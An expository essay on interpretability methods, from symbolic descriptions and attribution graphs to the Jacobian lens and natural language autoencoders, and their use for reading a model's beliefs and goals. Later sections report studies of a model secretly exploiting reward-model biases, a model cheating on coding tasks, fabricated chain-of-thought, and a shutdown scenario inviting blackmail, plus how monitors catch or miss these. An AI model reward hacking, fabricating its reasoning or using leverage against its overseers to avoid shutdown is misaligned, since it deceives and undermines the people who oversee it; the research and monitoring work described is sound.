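The networks trained on only 200 examples did not learn the task. The networks in the last row did learn it, and answered new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. They could do this by learning which tokens belong to which role, without working out the relation between the words in the example. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a small vocabulary and fixed roles failed, but networks with larger vocabularies succeeded.

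The flip rate also depended on the amount of training. Networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens first learned an accurate solution with a low flip rate, but the rate rose sharply after much longer training. A network can therefore change from one kind of processing to another while its answers on ordinary tests hardly change.

The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that seem suited to symbols, such as using the same weights at every position, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even simple feedforward networks without attention showed the same signs of symbolic processing. This goes against the idea that language models acquire symbols because their design already resembles a symbol system.

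### Arithmetic by heuristics

Schools teach arithmetic as a procedure, which makes it a natural place to look for symbolic rules in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that several models use a "bag of heuristics" for simple arithmetic, rather than following a general algorithm or simply recalling memorised sums. They identified the parts of each model that mattered most for the task, then examined individual units. Many of these units responded to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single unit computed the answer.

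As a simplified example, suppose one unit responds when the first number is between 25 and 29 and the second is between 60 and 64. It supports every answer from 85 to 93. Another unit responds when the last digits are 7 and 4, and it supports every answer that ends in 1. Given 27 + 64, both units are active, and 91 is the only answer that both support, so the network gets the sum right without carrying a 1.

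This would help explain why Sutter and colleagues could not find a carry variable that Llama-3.1-8B relied on in ordinary sums. A symbolic program for addition would correctly predict most of such a model's answers but misdescribe the steps that produce them. It would also fail to predict the model's mistakes, which should occur where too few heuristics apply or where the heuristics support the wrong answer.

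### How far the findings conflict

McCoy and colleagues found symbolic structure in the way GPT-OSS encodes an arithmetic problem, while Nikankin and colleagues found no symbolic procedure for solving one. Both can be right, because a model may encode which number comes first and which second, and then use this information in a set of heuristics.

The GPT-OSS experiment does not rule this out. The researchers replaced the vectors of the problem but not those of the answer, so the model still had to calculate the answer with its own weights. The first heuristic above requires a term that is present only when two numbers meet a joint condition. A TPR has no such term because it adds up the contributions of the individual numbers. If the model uses such heuristics, they could still operate on the replaced vectors when it writes the answer. This is only a possibility, because Nikankin and colleagues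 studied other models and simpler problems.

The results do conflict with the broader claims that language models generally reason with symbols and that they only combine heuristics. The networks that Li and Webb trained could do the same task either way, depending on their training data. A small vocabulary with few rules favoured the non-symbolic solution, at least at first. Heuristics might work well for arithmetic partly because it has only ten digits, but Li and Webb did not test this explanation. Researchers therefore have to test for symbolic processing separately for each task and model.

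### Smolensky's verdict after 1988

In 1988 Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to approximate intuitive processing roughly and conscious rule-following well. McCoy and colleagues think their results support his general view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but match them only approximately in practice. They call this view limitivism. It lies between eliminativism and the view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured, that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

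One of their reasons is that edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers supplied the roles. If those roles were slightly wrong, the edits would sometimes fail even on a perfectly symbolic network.

The results at the full stops give a stronger reason. The decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the TPRs fitted to those vectors. The TPRs were built from the correct words and positions, so they could restore information that the model's vectors had lost or blurred. But the decoder was trained only on the model's vectors, so it would be unlikely to do better with TPRs unless those vectors already had a similar structure, with some noise or other variation added.

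"Rough" now looks too pessimistic for symbolic descriptions of the content of a network's states. On tasks with a clear structure, a TPR can replace a language model's vectors with almost no loss of accuracy, and most edits to the TPR's parts have the expected effect. But Smolensky was grading descriptions of processing, which DISCOVER does not test. His expectation holds up well for arithmetic, because the rules fit a model's answers much better than they fit the steps that produce them. The mechanism Yang and colleagues found is a better candidate for an exception. It applies an abstract rule in a few symbolic steps without first retrieving the rule as a sentence, whereas Smolensky thought a network would come closest to following rules by retrieving them that way.

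The tasks also favoured symbolic descriptions because a short program could solve every problem given to GPT-OSS, whereas Smolensky's conclusion also covered skills such as fluent speech. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language mixes regular structure with statistical judgments that language models handle better than any known symbolic program. They leave the study of the vectors underlying those judgments to future work.

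## What can symbolic descriptions say about a trained model's beliefs and goals?

A researcher can edit GPT-OSS's vectors so that the model treats the economists, rather than the tourists, as polite. But people who inspect a model before relying on it usually want to know other things, such as whether it believes what a user has told it or is planning to hide a mistake.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough to determine a model's beliefs or goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole sentence isn't enough, because a model might represent "banks refuse loans to this group" as a fact about the world or as a goal, and it would handle loan applications very differently in each case.

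In philosophy, a proposition is what a sentence expresses. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of 0.5. A tensor product representation can hold the structure of a proposition. Specifying the attitude adds information about how the system uses that structure as a whole.

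Attitudes such as beliefs and goals that are active at a given moment would be in a network's activations. Others, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that the weights of a distributed network contain a separate state for each belief. Chalmers thinks a network can have attitudes without being built around them, and he proposes a broad notion of attitudes that doesn't require a mind. By this definition, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70.

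### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers's main proposal is a "thought log", in which a second system uses the computational facts about a model to list its attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would link each entry to its reasons and the mechanism that produced it.

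No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log would have to be limited to active judgments, or to the most important ones. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

Chalmers also asks what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Many theories appeal to information (what the state normally correlates with) or to use (what the state makes the system do). A linear probe tests for information, and an intervention tests for use. Chalmers cites a network trained on Othello games as a case with both kinds of evidence. Probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile, and when researchers changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

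Most probes test one proposition at a time, but Feng and colleagues built one that assembles propositions from parts. One probe finds names in the activations, such as "Greg", and another finds countries, such as "Italy". A third matches names to countries by comparing their vectors along a set of directions in which vectors that belong together have similar values. Together, the probes produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

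Even this method finds only the kinds of proposition its designers had in mind. It also needs training examples for which the researcher knows the truth. Researchers can get such examples for a board game or a small invented world, but rarely for a model's goals.

Reading the reasoning that some language models write out before answering does not reliably avoid these problems. That reasoning is already in sentences and often mentions goals, but it can be incomplete or false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to reach and made up an intermediate result that would lead there.

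### Features and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that no researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to convert an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the vector from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and a feature often responds to one recognisable thing.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature in the model, its responses kept returning to the bridge. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature. According to Chalmers, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted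 them.

Chalmers thinks this method suits concepts much better than propositions. Giving each proposition its own feature would soon become impractical, since 1,000 names and 200 countries produce 200,000 statements of the form "X lives in Y". And if the features for "Australia" and "hot" are both active, the list of active features doesn't show whether the model represents Australia as hot.

An attribution graph adds the connections between features. Lindsey and colleagues made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

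1. They trained a replacement for part of the model's computation, with 30 million features in place of the original units.
2. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output.
3. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model to test whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

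For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". The two-step description is correct but incomplete, because the graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, since insight is hard to measure. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

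Parts of the model also remain unexplained by design. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the difference. The graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

A later paper, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a program that does the grouping with little human help. On two graphs about capital cities, its groups scored an average of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. These scores measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error nodes, so we can't use them to tell whether the share of prompts has risen above a quarter.

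### A goal and a habit

Researchers can study a model's goal more easily if they trained the goal into it themselves. Marks and colleagues trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They taught it that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases without telling the user.

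Lindsey and colleagues examined why this model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The stronger paths to "chocolate" ran directly from features that are active for recipes in general, so the model seemed to have a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Features for reward-model biases also raised the score of "chocolate", but quite weakly, so a wish to please the reward model may explain only part of the answer.

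Suppressing the features for the biases changed the answer to "vegetables". The goal therefore affected the answer, although most of the push towards "chocolate" came from elsewhere. An accurate log entry would include the goal, but not as the only reason.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is able to put into words, whether or not it does so. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the words the model goes on to produce. If *h* is the vector at layer ℓ and *h*_final is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, they calculate

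$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}$$

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns final vectors into word scores gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. A representation counts as verbalizable if it lies along such a direction, which means that across many contexts it makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The average matters because a representation might lead to a word in one particular text without being a general way of encoding it.

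At any position, only a few of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered "6". On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

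They also tested whether different processes use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent as expected. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

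Arithmetic worked better in another test. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. The model's intermediate results followed the steps of the symbolic calculation, although a set of heuristics could still have produced each result.

### What lies outside the J-space

Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space, even when it needs the same information. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its vectors while it read the question that followed.

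| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Changes from García Márquez to Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Still detected |

The results were similar across eight passages. It is hard to describe the altered model with a single belief about the language, because "it believes the passage is in French" predicts the first two results, while "it believes the passage is in Spanish" predicts the other two.

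The J-space contains a small part of the model's activity. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The first third of the layers has almost no readable content. Much of the activity outside the J-space concerns grammar and bookkeeping, such as where a line of text should end.

The J-space can strongly affect the model's answers despite its small share of the variation. The researchers split the vectors for concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 5%.

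The effect of removing J-space content also depended on the task. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell less if it could write out its steps. The researchers have no general way to predict which tasks need the J-space.

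The readout is also a list of single tokens, so Chalmers's objection to lists of concepts applies to it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together with no indication of how they are related. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readouts make no sense to people.

The problem is more serious when the words concern goals. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model writes anything, its readout includes "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the test, so these words don't show that it intends to blackmail the executive. They are equally compatible with the model considering blackmail, rejecting it, or recognising that the emails give it the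 opportunity.

### Translating activations into sentences

The outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are complex and need interpretation themselves. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a practical reason to use sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe its own activations in ordinary prose.

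*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the prediction closely matches the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

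A close match doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Suppose a vector encodes that a user is planning a trip to Rome, and the verbalizer writes "the user is planning a trip to Rome in spring". If the reconstructor ignores the season, the invented detail doesn't worsen the match. A false statement could even improve the match if the verbalizer always used it for vectors of a certain kind and the reconstructor learned which vectors it stood for.

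*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this weakness in 40 conversations. A monitor model compared the true account of an activation with eight rival accounts. When the rivals described other activations, the monitor chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore identify the activation they came from almost perfectly, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular claim about it is true.

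In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of on a single reconstructed vector. In three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

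*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether explanations could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled it, or expose a fabrication it hadn't admitted. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. Extensions to the method, including using activations from several layers and positions, reduced the number of false claims.

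These explanations can still help an investigator who treats doubtful sentences as leads to check. In a log, those sentences would appear as facts. According to the authors' LessWrong summary of the original work, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the explanations than without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

### A belief that holds in one direction

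A correct statement about a model's belief may still hold only for some inputs. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disturbed the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring the answer back, apart from restoring those just before the output.

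Researchers can then retrain that layer so that the model answers "Rome". A natural description of the result is "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and Chalmers discusses how well it fits.

| Prompt after the change | Prediction from the belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome | Rome |
| A question about how to see the Eiffel Tower | Go to Rome | Advice to fly to Rome |
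| "Rome has a tower called" | The Eiffel Tower | Not the Eiffel Tower |

The second result is good evidence for the belief because the model combines the new location with what it has learned about travel. The third is evidence against it, but less than it may seem, because a person with the same belief might name one of Rome's other towers. A fair comparison would also check whether the original model completes "Paris has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If it does, the edited belief is narrower than an ordinary one.

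The description's accuracy depends on the inputs, as it did for the thermostat unit with a slightly wrong weight, so a tester should report the tested range along with any score. The model answers as if the tower were in Rome when the prompt names the tower first, but the description has failed on at least one prompt that names the city first.

Descriptions of a model's goals also need to specify the settings they cover. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. After further safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but was still misaligned when it worked as a programming agent. The description "it has no harmful goals" would have matched only its behavior in the chat tests.

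### Monitoring with a partial translation

Catching harmful behaviour may not require a complete translation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian lens could already help with monitoring, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and its output is readable enough to flag conversations for a person to review.

When the model that had learned to cheat received 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in the readout at the start of its answers. A version without the special training showed essentially none of them. In the model trained to please reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the user asked for 17 times 23. The readouts didn't contain a sentence about either model's goal, but they were enough to distinguish each model from a normal one.

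A partial readout can also suggest an experiment. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5's readout included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Its recognition of the test had therefore been one reason for its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still refused on ethical grounds in most of the other runs.

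The value of a flag depends on how often it is right. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve deception, and a monitor flags 60 of these along with 1% of the honest ones. Reviewers would have 1,059 conversations to read, and about 6% of them would involve deception, compared with 0.1% overall. The monitor would be very useful even though it misses 40 of the deceptive conversations. But 40 honest requests are too few to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1%, since a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest conversations would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 40.

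The lack of a flag is much weaker evidence. In the same example, it lowers the chance that a conversation involves deception only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that when attribution graphs reveal no problem, the suspicion that a model is dangerous should fall only slightly, because the method could easily have missed one. The Jacobian lens may also miss some behaviours more often than others. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, just as it continues a passage in Spanish after the swap to French.
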